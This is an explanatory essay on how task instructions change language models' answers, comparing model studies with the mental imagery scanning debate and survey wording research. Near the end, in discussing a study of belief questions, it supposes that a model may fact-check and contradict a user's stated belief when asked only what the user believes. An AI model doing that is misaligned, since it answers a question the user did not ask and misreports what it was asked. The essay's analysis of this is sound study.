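# How Task Instructions Change Language Models' Stated Beliefs and Answers

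## What can a task instruction change in a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. People use these programs to answer factual questions, estimate quantities and judge probabilities. The answers depend on the question and on any task instructions that come with it, such as "guess", "calculate", "answer from memory" or "give the first thing that comes to mind". Task instructions specify how to answer a question without changing its subject. A model can give different answers to the same question under different task instructions, so its answers are hard to interpret as evidence of what it knows or believes. Psychologists who asked people to form mental images and survey researchers who asked people for their opinions had the same difficulty long before language models existed.

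A model's *stated belief* is what it gives as true or probable when someone asks, whatever produced the statement. Its *stored knowledge* is the information held in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, whether or not a given prompt brings that information out. The two can differ. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95 to 98% of the facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts when they had to answer straight away.

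### From prompt to answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to write, including the question, the task instruction, and any examples, documents or earlier conversation. Software splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" a still lower one. The program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities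 of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Each prompt therefore produces a probability distribution over possible answers, and changing any word of the prompt can shift that distribution.

Sampling is the random draw that turns the distribution into one particular reply. Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the probability of drawing that token is

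$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

In a worked example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the candidates to follow "The dog chased" are "cat" with a score of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and doubling it lowers the probability to about 0.50. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the top token. Users of some current models can't change the temperature. On Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026, it must stay at 1.0, according to the cloud provider AWS's page on the model, *Claude Fable 5*.

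A model trained only to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it, perhaps by adding more questions. To make it respond to instructions, developers use instruction tuning, which trains it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative responses and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Barolo stresses that both steps change the model's probability distribution itself. The effect of a word like "guess" therefore depends on what a model has learned from ordinary text and from these examples and rankings, and may well differ between models.

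Instructions can also come from more than one party. An application's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user often never sees, and the user asks a question in a separate user prompt. The two can conflict, as when a user types "just guess" but the system prompt forbids guessing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" for resolving such conflicts.

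Thinking, in the technical sense, is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Users can prompt for it ("let's think step by step"), and developers now train models to produce it without such a prompt. It can change the answer because a model puts each token through a fixed number of layers of computation. A model that starts with the answer has to do all the work in one pass through those layers, but if it first writes out a date, a subtraction and a check, each of those tokens gets its own pass, and the answer can draw on the results. According to OpenAI, models may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, depending on the problem. Users usually control the amount only loosely, through an "effort" setting.

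### One quantity under four instructions

Suppose a researcher asks a model "For how many full years did George III reign?" a thousand times under each of four instructions and counts the replies. George III came to the British throne on 25 October 1760 and died on 29 January 1820, so the correct answer is 59. Subtracting 1760 from 1820 gives 60, which is wrong because he died before that year's anniversary of his accession. The reply counts below are invented.

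| Instruction | 59 | 60 | 63 | Another number | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall it | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Give your best guess | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Work it out | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Give the first number that comes to mind | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

(The 63 is Queen Victoria's reign, a likely confusion.)

The share of correct replies is highest when the model calculates, lower when it guesses, lower still when it recalls and lowest when it answers on impulse. These differences don't show that the model knows the fact better in some rows than in others, because its parameters, and therefore its stored knowledge, are the same in all four. The instruction changes some step between that knowledge and the reply.

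### Four places where an instruction can act

An instruction can change how the model interprets the task. "Give the first number that comes to mind" could mean either "answer the question about George III quickly" or "free-associate", in which case 7 is as good a reply as 59. Some of the 0.20 under "another number" could come from the second reading.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, measured how a prompt's emphasis changes the answers of three small models. They showed each model pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs and the three permitted labels stayed the same, while the prompts drew attention to different relations. With a neutral prompt, the model Qwen3-4B labelled 81% of the real contradictions correctly. A prompt oriented towards contradiction raised this to 97%,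 and one oriented towards uncertainty cut it to 54%. Overall accuracy was about 86% under both the neutral and contradiction prompts, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift between them. The smallest model, SmolLM2, gave at least half of the pairs a different label under some prompt. However, Kim and colleagues used only a few hand-written prompts, and they acknowledge that separating the effect of a prompt's orientation from the effect of its particular words would require families of paraphrases.

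A task instruction can also change which stored facts the model uses to answer a question. "Recall it" points towards a remembered phrase such as "reigned for 59 years", while "Work it out" points towards the dates the reign began and ended, which appear in far more texts and which the model may reproduce more reliably. Very small changes in the preceding text can matter here. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer, with no other help, and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had two or more tokens. Unlike a task instruction, this cue gives away part of the answer, so the figure doesn't estimate how much rewording can achieve. It does show how much an answer depends on its start, which is also where the study found the models' uncertainty to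 be greatest. An instruction to reply at once makes the model commit to an answer at that point.

An instruction can also change how much computation the model does before answering. In the invented table, "work it out" does well because the model writes down 1760 and 1820, subtracts, and can then notice the months. Asking for "the first number that comes to mind" may not stop a current model from working through the problem first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, while Claude Fable 5.2 went on thinking at medium effort and above. The settings may not allow thinking to be turned off either. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, lists several models on which thinking is always on, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any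 request that sets effort to "none".

Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that some Claude models may also skip thinking on easy questions at lower effort. A model may therefore do a hidden calculation before a quick answer and none before one presented as worked out. Researchers can check how many thinking tokens went into a reply, since both companies' interfaces can report the number.

Finally, an instruction can change the rule for reporting. Whatever the model has retrieved and computed, it can give a bare number, round it, hedge ("about 60 years"), or abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". The first two rows of the table differ only in this respect. Removing the 0.20 of refusals from the "recall" row and dividing the remaining figures by 0.80 gives exactly the "guess" row. In this invented case, "guess" removed the option to abstain without bringing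 out any extra knowledge. Because the model now answered where it had previously abstained, the share of correct replies rose from 48% to 60%, and the share of wrong numbers rose from 32% to 40%.

Real instructions probably change several things at once. Telling a model to "guess" might make it abstain less, reason more briefly and give more round numbers, and these effects could partly cancel out in the final score.

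### Framing artefacts and task changes

Some of these differences are faults in the model or the test, and others are correct behaviour. A *framing artefact* is a change in the answer caused by wording that leaves the question's meaning unchanged. A *task change* is a change in the answer that occurs because the new wording changes what is being asked. For example, "What is the average?" and "Name the first number you think of" are different questions, so a model that answers 24 to one and 7 to the other has not contradicted itself. Similarly, 59 is the correct answer to "How many full years did George III reign?", and 60 is a good answer to "Roughly how long did George III reign?"

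Decisions under uncertainty allow the line to be drawn exactly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and stated the rule for deciding in three ways. One version tells the model to act if the probability $p$ of disease is above 33%. Another tells it that a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm. Acting is then better when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm:

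$$2p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The remaining version offers a bet at 2:1, which wins two units if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. The bet pays on average when $2p - (1-p) > 0$, which is again $p > \tfrac{1}{3}$. A model that puts the probability at 50% should act in all three versions, and if it acts in one and declines in another, the difference is a framing artefact. If the threshold is raised to 67%, the model should switch to not acting even though its estimate is still 50%. This is a task change, and the model is following its instructions correctly, though it could look inconsistent to someone who saw only the two decisions. Smolin and Wilder found that framing effects were much rarer in the most capable models they tested.

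Ordinary wording seldom has such an equation. A workable test is to imagine a respondent with fixed information and a fixed degree of uncertainty, and ask whether the new wording gives that respondent a reason to answer differently. Switching between "best guess" and "best estimate" gives little or no reason, so a large shift in answers would look like an artefact. Switching between "recall it" and "guess" gives an unsure respondent a reason, since a guess is allowed to be wrong. The prompts that Kim and colleagues used are harder to classify. If "look for contradiction" only adds emphasis, the correct label for each pair stays the same and the shift is an artefact. If the model treats it as a request to flag anything that might be a contradiction, the label requires less evidence and the task has changed.

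### Why one reply cannot locate the cause

Suppose the researcher asks once under each instruction, and the model answers 59 when told to "recall it" and 60 when told to "give your best guess". Chance alone could explain the difference. In the invented "guess" row, two replies to the identical prompt match with a probability of about $0.60^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.45$, so they differ more often than they agree. The researcher needs enough replies under each wording to compare the distributions before attributing the difference to the instruction. Researchers can read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly from some models, but when a model thinks before answering, those probabilities depend on the thinking text, which varies from run to run.

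Repetition settles whether an instruction made a difference. It does not settle where. The reply "60" could come about in any of these ways:

- The model took the question to be asking for a rough figure.
- It retrieved a phrase like "a reign of sixty years" from some popular history.
- It retrieved both dates correctly, subtracted, and stopped before checking the months.
- It arrived at 59 and rounded, because a guess sounds more natural as a round number.

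All four produce the same two digits. Only the second involves a mistaken or imprecise memory of the length of the reign, and in the last, the model had the right answer but reported a different one. Reading the model's thinking is of limited help, because Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI does not return the raw text. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat any single output as a noisy sign of an underlying degree of belief (a latent belief) and ask the model about every case in 16 different wordings.

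## What did the dispute over mental imagery show about instructions?

From the 1970s onwards, psychologists argued about what people have in their heads when they picture something. Some held that a mental image is like a picture, with its parts laid out in a kind of space that attention can move across. Others held that it is more like a description, in the same format as other thoughts, and differs from them only in being about how things look. Researchers couldn't inspect the images, so they told people to imagine things and timed their responses. The dispute then became about the instruction, because a response time might reflect either the format of the image or how people interpreted "imagine". Similarly, a model's answer of "60" for the length of George III's reign could come from its memory or from the way it reports a guess.

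### Scanning a memorised map

In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978), Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball had 11 students memorise a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake. The students drew the landmarks from memory until each was within 0.64 cm of its true position. With the map out of sight, they pictured it while a recording named a landmark for them to focus on, followed by a second word. If that word named another landmark, they had to imagine a black speck flying to it in a straight line, as fast as they could while still seeing the speck, and press a button when it arrived.

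The seven landmarks made 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Average response times rose in a nearly straight line with distance, with a correlation of 0.97 (a perfect straight line would give 1). An earlier experiment in the same paper, with letters spaced along a line, had addressed the alternative explanation that people run through a memorised list, with more items between points that are farther apart. Times rose with distance even when no other letter lay between the start and the target. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images are "quasi-pictorial", meaning that they preserve distances as the experience of seeing a picture does.

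They then used the same map with different instructions. One new group of 11 students focused on the first landmark as before, but heard nothing about scanning and only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second landmark was on the map. The correlation between time and distance fell to 0.09, and the students answered faster. Another group of 11 "zoomed in" until the first landmark filled the image and the rest of the island was out of view, and had to "see" the second landmark before responding. This group also heard nothing about a speck or scanning, but the correlation was 0.89.

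Kosslyn and colleagues concluded from the contrast that distance affects response times only when people consult their images. They argued that if the times had come from an abstract list that included the distances, the quick group should have shown the effect too. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a person can remember that the island has a lake without remembering where it is. The quick group may not have used stored locations in any format.

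### Tacit knowledge

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed in 1981 that the scanning times came from *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't always put into words. People know that crossing a longer distance takes more time, so if they are told to imagine a speck flying across a map, they will take longer over the longer flights, whatever format their image has. *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) gives the example of asking someone to imagine a performance of the Minute Waltz. If they finished in ten seconds, we would naturally conclude that they hadn't done what was asked. Taking about a minute is part of the task, so it isn't evidence of how the brain stores music.

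Pylyshyn also describes a box that gives out long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after one particular longer sequence. An engineer could take the box apart and never find a mechanism behind this rule, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and the rule is "i before e except after c". The same box would follow a different rule if it transmitted another language. Pylyshyn claims that scanning times likewise follow a regularity in the world people are imagining, one that doesn't have to be built into the structure of the mind (the "cognitive architecture").

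The two explanations predict different effects of instructions. If a pattern comes from people's beliefs about the situation or the task, changing those beliefs should change the pattern in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs. Pylyshyn calls such a pattern "cognitively penetrable". A pattern that comes from fixed machinery should stay the same when beliefs change.

Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon tested this with a real map that had a light at each location. When people switched on one light, the previous one went out at the same moment. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the newly lit place. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the two places. In another experiment, people focused on one place on a memorised map, heard the name of a second, and gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first. This requires attention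 to the second place, and people were told to use their image, but distance again had no effect on response times.

| Instruction, after focusing on one place | Did response time rise with distance? |
|---|---|
| Imagine a speck flying to the second place and press when it arrives | Yes (correlation 0.97) |
| Zoom in on the first place, then press when you "see" the second | Yes (0.89) |
| Decide quickly whether the second place is on the map | No (0.09) |
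| Imagine the light moving to the second place and press when you "see" it | No |
| Give the compass direction from the second place to the first | No |

The first three results are from Kosslyn and colleagues and the last two from Pylyshyn. The compass task damages the picture theory most, because people couldn't do it without knowing where both places were. A defender can still reply that the image could be spatial even if scanning is optional. People may be able to jump from one part of an image to another, just as they can look away from a real map and back at a different spot. But the rise in times with distance doesn't show that the image has distances in it, because the rise depends on what people think they should be doing.

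The test is also one-sided, because a pattern can survive new instructions and still come from belief. Pylyshyn grants this, since people often keep a belief after hearing that it is false. His view of mental rotation also seems to have changed. In rotation experiments, people take longer to match two drawings of an object the more one is turned relative to the other. The 1981 paper listed rotation alongside scanning as something that instructions could influence. By 2002 he called it robust and "probably not cognitively penetrable", and attributed it to general limits on working memory and computation, which would apply to any format.

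One of Pylyshyn's examples concerns answers rather than times. Suppose people are asked to imagine someone writing "759 + 356 =" on a blackboard and then carrying on, and to say what number appears next. They may work out the sum (1115), guess at it, or report whatever comes to mind, depending on what they think the request means. He counts these as different tasks, so someone who "sees" 1000 hasn't shown that they are bad at addition. In the terms used above for language models, switching from one of these tasks to another is a task change.

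### What the respondents expected

*Demand characteristics* are cues in an experiment that tell respondents what behaviour the experimenter expects. Critics suspected that people in scanning studies had worked out the hypothesis, or picked it up from the experimenter, and timed their button presses to fit. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn separates this objection from his own. He argues that people are doing the task properly rather than trying to please anyone, because "imagine" means simulating what one would see. An experiment can therefore rule out one objection without ruling out the other.

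Mitchell and Richman (1980) told people what a scanning experiment varied and measured, and asked them to predict the result. People predicted that times would rise with distance, so a participant who wanted to comply would know how to respond. But naming distance and time gives away most of the answer. In the original map experiment, none of the 11 students reported having suspected the hypothesis, even after the experimenters explained it. People's predictions of the scanning speed were also wrong by about a factor of ten. These findings count against deliberate compliance but do little to rule out tacit knowledge, since people can imagine a speck taking longer to travel farther without suspecting the hypothesis.

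Intons-Peterson (1983) gave experimenters different expectations about whether imagery or perception would produce better performance, and found that the results could shift to match. Jolicoeur and Kosslyn replied in 1985 that times in her own data still rose with distance whatever the experimenters expected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* recounts. The experimenters' expectations could therefore bias a comparison between imagining and seeing, but they did not create the distance effect. The tacit knowledge explanation again remains possible, because a person simulating a scan would produce that effect under either expectation.

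To answer Pylyshyn, researchers needed a task that never asked anyone to imagine or scan. Finke and Pinker devised one in 1982. People saw a few dots, which disappeared before an arrow appeared on the blank field. They had to decide as quickly as possible whether the arrow pointed at a place where a dot had been. Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, repeated this with 45 students and waits of up to ten seconds before the arrow appeared. The instructions didn't mention images, scanning or movement. When the arrow was between 1.5 and 12 cm from the dot, response times still rose by about 19 milliseconds per centimetre of distance.

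The result at zero distance, where the tip of the arrow lay on the dot's former position, was more informative. Responses were unusually slow, and 37% were wrong, compared with about 8% at distances of 3 cm and more. Pinker and colleagues attribute this to small errors in remembered position. An error of half a centimetre hardly changes the direction of a distant dot, but it can put a very close dot well off the arrow's line.

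They then described the whole experiment to 48 other students, told them the highest and lowest values to use, and asked them to predict times and error rates. The students predicted the straight-line rise but missed the slow responses at zero. They also predicted that errors would increase with distance, but errors were most common at the shortest distances. People acting out their expectations would have produced different results, so this is good evidence against demand characteristics in the arrow task. Pylyshyn gave less weight to the same kind of mismatch in the 1982 study. He points out that the researchers hadn't foreseen the slow responses at the shortest distance either, and that some separate mechanism, such as crowded attention, could have caused them while tacit knowledge produced the rest of the line.

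He had also argued that a visible surface could supply the spatial structure, because a person can project an imagined path onto a real screen. Pinker and colleagues therefore had 16 students memorise the dots, close their eyes, and listen to each arrow's position and direction, given as grid coordinates and a clock face number. Response times rose with distance over the three longest distance bands, but were also high for the shortest. The screen can't explain this rise, since the students had their eyes closed. However, the task was much harder, with responses taking around six seconds, and three points are fairly weak evidence of a linear trend.

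Without instructions to scan, people scanned only some of the time. When Finke and Pinker showed people far enough in advance where the arrow would appear, the distance effect vanished, apparently because people had already worked out the direction of each dot. The instructions stayed the same, so the timing of a cue can change a respondent's strategy, as can the wording of a request.

The arrow task may not support the original map result, because the two tasks seem to involve different mental processes. For *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms* (2006), Borst, Kosslyn and Denis gave the same 16 people both tasks with the same arrangement of dots. Response times rose with distance in both, by 81 milliseconds per centimetre when people imagined a moving spot and by 52 when they judged arrows. People who scanned quickly in one task weren't reliably quick in the other.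 Borst and colleagues suggest that people transform the image in the first task and shift their attention across it in the second.

A second experiment with 16 new people added a version of the arrow task in which every arrow pointed at a dot and people had to imagine a spot moving from the arrow to the dot. Individual scanning speeds in this version correlated with those in the map-style task, which gave a similar instruction, but not with those in the ordinary arrow task, which used the same display. The samples were small, and a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to count as significant, so the missing correlations are weak evidence on their own. Still, the pattern suggests that the instruction affected what people did more than the display did. If so, the ordinary arrow task shows that people can scan without being told to, but it doesn't establish what they were doing when they followed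 the speck.

### Knowledge that a direct question misses

Telling people to imagine something can cause errors, but it can also bring out knowledge that a plain question doesn't reach. The psychologists Schwartz and Black (1999) asked people whether a wide glass and a narrow glass, filled to the same level, would start to pour at the same angle of tilt. People misjudged this when they answered directly. They did better when they imagined water in each glass and tilted the glass until the water would reach the rim, correctly tilting the narrow glass further.

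That is the right answer, and the geometry is simple. As a glass tilts, the water's surface stays level, so inside the glass it seems to pivot about the centre. At an angle $\theta$, water in a glass of radius $r$ has climbed $r\tan\theta$ up the lower side. If the rim is a height $g$ above the original water level, pouring begins when

$$\tan\theta = \frac{g}{r}$$

With a 2 cm gap, a glass of radius 2 cm starts to pour when tilted 45 degrees, and one of radius 4 cm at about 27 degrees. Presumably few people calculate these angles, but many have a lot of experience pouring drinks.

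A researcher who had used only the direct question would have concluded that people don't know how glasses pour. Pylyshyn's position can accommodate the result, since he insists that asking people a question is often a poor way of getting at what they tacitly know. He discusses a similar split over coloured filters, where some people report one colour when they imagine a yellow filter over a blue one and another when they simply say what would happen. (The light that gets through both is green.)

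Acting something out doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. Pylyshyn also describes unpublished experiments by Ian Howard in which people tried to catch falling metal rings behind a screen by poking a rod through a hole at the right moment. They timed it as if objects fall at a constant speed and heavier ones fall faster, both of which are false. Imagining or acting may draw on different knowledge than a direct question does, and whether the answer improves depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

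### When models are told to imagine

The method used in the imagery experiments can be applied to other instructions. A researcher keeps the material fixed and changes only the instruction, as with the island map. Separate respondents predict the result, and the researcher looks for differences between their predictions and actual performance, such as the slow responses at zero distance. The best test is a task like the arrows, where the instructions don't reveal the result. Such a task is harder to design for a language model, which may have been trained on the imagery literature and could reproduce a well-known finding from text alone.

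McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, dealt with part of that problem by writing 48 new items to use alongside 12 from a 1989 task that psychologists had thought required imagery. In a typical item, respondents imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, attach a capital J to the bottom centre, and say what the result looks like (an umbrella). One hundred people each heard recordings of 15 items and answered without drawing anything, while the models read the items as text. The researchers and 376 other people then rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a drawing of the intended figure.

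People averaged 2.85, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-Pro averaged 3.35 and 3.31. The study also counts OpenAI's o3, which averaged 3.13, as beating people, but that difference (p = 0.0067) misses the study's threshold of 0.0028, which adjusts for multiple comparisons. Most other models did worse than people, including all four with downloadable weights. People said some version of "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never did. People and models therefore differed in their rule for reporting, but 54 abstentions in 1,500 answers are too few to explain the gap between people and Gemini.

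GPT-5 scored higher with more reasoning effort, averaging 2.04 at minimal, 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at high. Telling o3 to generate and modify pictures at each step, instead of imagining them, lowered its score to 2.77. The study didn't test models on the same items without either the word "imagine" or a picture generator, so its results don't show what the instruction to imagine contributed. A model told to "work out the final shape" might have done just as well.

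These scores don't show what format the models used, because a program with no pictures in it could solve the umbrella item. Suppose it stores the letter D as a straight stroke from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and a curve that bulges out to (1, 1). Rotating a figure 90 degrees to the left moves each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. The stroke is now horizontal, from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the top of the curve is above the stroke's middle, at (−1, 1). Hanging a J from (−1, 0) gives a dome with a hooked handle. The program uses only numbers and a rule for changing them, but it reaches the same answer as rotating a picture would.

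The benefit of longer thinking doesn't settle the matter either. In another classic experiment, people took longer to imagine folding a paper shape when it needed more folds. Pylyshyn compares this with naming the fourth letter after M, which takes most people four steps because they know the alphabet one letter at a time. A task can need many steps because of how the knowledge is organised, whether that knowledge consists of pictures or sentences.

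McCarty and Morales think the models probably solved the task by manipulating language, and they take this as a challenge to the idea that the task requires pictures. The challenge is fair, but the companies don't disclose how the successful models are built, and training on images may have given the models spatial representations that aren't simply verbal. The drop in score with generated pictures doesn't do much to settle the question, since it could just mean that the picture generator drew the figures badly. One human participant had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images but ranked fifth out of the 100 on the task, which hints that success doesn't require conscious imagery.

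Asking models directly how vivid their images are does not solve the problem. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compared six open-weight models' ratings on two questionnaires with those of human samples totalling 2,743 people. It examined which ratings rose and fell together when the others were held constant. In people, these links grouped the items much as the questionnaires do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance, the human groupings scored 0.87 to 1.0 for a questionnaire divided by sense (sight, smell, touch and so on) and 0.27 to 0.40 for one divided by visual scene. The models' median was 0, because most produced a single cluster.

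Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that human ratings reflect memories built up through bodily experience, which text can't supply. But their prompts could explain at least part of the result. To imitate human variety, most of the prompts told the model how good its imagery was. One version said it had aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, and that people with the condition typically describe a "blank mind's eye". That prompt calls for low ratings of a sunrise or a bonfire, which makes it an almost pure demand characteristic. Because it pushes every rating in the same direction, it could also help to merge the items into one cluster.

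## Which survey wording effects appear in language models?

Survey researchers measure the effect of wording more directly than the imagery psychologists could. In a *split-ballot experiment*, they randomly split respondents into two halves, give each half a different wording of the same question, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the halves should hold similar opinions, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording.

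According to CBS News, Donald Rugg found in research published in 1941 that 75% of Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy but only 54% would "forbid" them. The two answers amount to the same thing, so the 21-point gap in this classic example looks like an effect of the wording. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser experimented with the same verbs in the 1970s and reported the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

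Earlier questions can affect survey answers as much as wording does. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a Cold War survey that split its respondents into two halves. In one half, 37% would allow communist reporters into the United States. The other half was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Most said yes, and 73% of this half then agreed to admit communist reporters. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, had already reviewed many effects of how questions are asked, including those of question length and the treatment of "don't know" answers.

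### How people arrive at an answer

The psychologists Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) divide answering into four stages. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, in *Background Papers*, illustrate an earlier version with people who are asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Each stage can go wrong:

- **Comprehension.** Some people take "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before it.
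- **Retrieval.** Two similar visits can merge into one in memory.
- **Judgement.** Someone remembers a visit but has to work out whether it was recent enough to count.
- **Response.** Someone leaves out an embarrassing visit, or decides that a phone call counts because the interviewer seems to want a complete list.

People don't always go through the stages in order, and some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

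Zaller and Feldman concentrate on the middle two stages. They argue that most people don't have a ready-made opinion on most political issues. Instead, people have a stock of "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side or the other, and these often conflict. When people are asked a question, they answer by averaging the few considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but recently used ones are more likely to. One teacher in their data wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

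A small calculation shows how this can produce both unstable answers and order effects. Suppose 60% of a person's considerations favour "yes", and the person draws five at random and goes with the majority. The probability of "yes" is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

Two interviews would then produce the same answer only about 57% of the time ($0.68^2 + 0.32^2$). If an earlier question guarantees that one of the five considerations favours "yes", the probability of a "yes" rises from 0.68 to 0.82, although the person's stock of considerations is the same. These figures are invented, but real answers are about as unstable. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions six months apart, only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

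To test the theory, interviewers also asked people what came to mind. The balance of remarks made just before answering correlated with the answer at about 0.40, and the balance of remarks made just after at about 0.70. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of this difference to errors in recording the answers, but people may also have produced reasons to fit what they had just said. The data also don't clearly show that people average the considerations that come to mind. In an earlier draft, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) interpreted the same survey as evidence, though not conclusive, that a single dominant consideration determines the answer.

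A language model also reads a question, draws on stored information and produces an answer, so the four stages are a convenient way to sort the evidence, though a model may not go through them itself.

### Comprehension: "Do I believe that?"

People interpret a question partly by considering what would make sense to ask. After rating their marriage, they may take a question about their general happiness to mean everything apart from the marriage. Tourangeau and colleagues attribute this to a rule of conversation that speakers avoid repeating themselves.

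Something similar may happen when a model gets a question with an obvious answer. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options were "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", because the user just said so. Half of the 1,000 statements were true and half were false. They repeated the prompts with 18 expressions in place of "believe", such as "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident".

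With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when the statement was false. The correct answer is the same whatever the verb, so these differences are framing artefacts. The five largest models did well on false statements at every level of stated confidence from "0% confident" to "80% confident", but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points at "100% confident".

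The models' written reasoning suggests that they went wrong by judging whether a statement was true instead of whether the user believed it. One prompt said that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, and asked whether the user supposed so. Gemma 3 12B replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered "no". In about 43% of the reasoning texts that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model checked the facts in this way. When the statement was false, the model answered correctly in 25% of these texts, compared with 76% of the others.

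That comparison can't show that fact-checking causes the errors, since some prompts may cause both. Nguyen and Salim therefore added to the prompt a sentence that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on false statements.

| Expression | No added instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
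| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

The conference version of the study, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, tested nine models and reported a rise from 51% to 88% when the instruction forbade fact-checking. The closest equivalent in the later paper is the rise from 48.3% to 80.7% in the first row. For "believe" alone, the later paper's average across individual models is 62% without the instruction and 93% with it. The gain depends on which models and verbs are averaged, but it is above 30 points in all three comparisons.

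All three added sentences also reminded the model that the question was about "the user's stated belief". The reminder alone might have helped by making the question clearer, but it can't account for most of the gain, which seems to come from the ban itself. In the first row, accuracy rose by only 8.5 points when the model got the reminder along with permission to check facts.

These errors are weak evidence about what the models can do, since one sentence removes most of them. They also vary between models. With the word "believe", Gemma 3 27B was already right about 97% of the false statements without the ban, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B rose from 33% to 96% when the ban was added. "Misunderstanding" may not be the right word for these errors, because a model could interpret the question correctly and still prioritize correcting a falsehood if its training rewarded that. The ban would fix either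 problem. The study also had no human respondents, and some people might well answer "no" to such a strange question.

### Retrieval and judgement: the effect of an earlier answer

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When people were asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. When they were asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. On Zaller and Feldman's account, thoughts about the first politician were still fresh when people judged the second.

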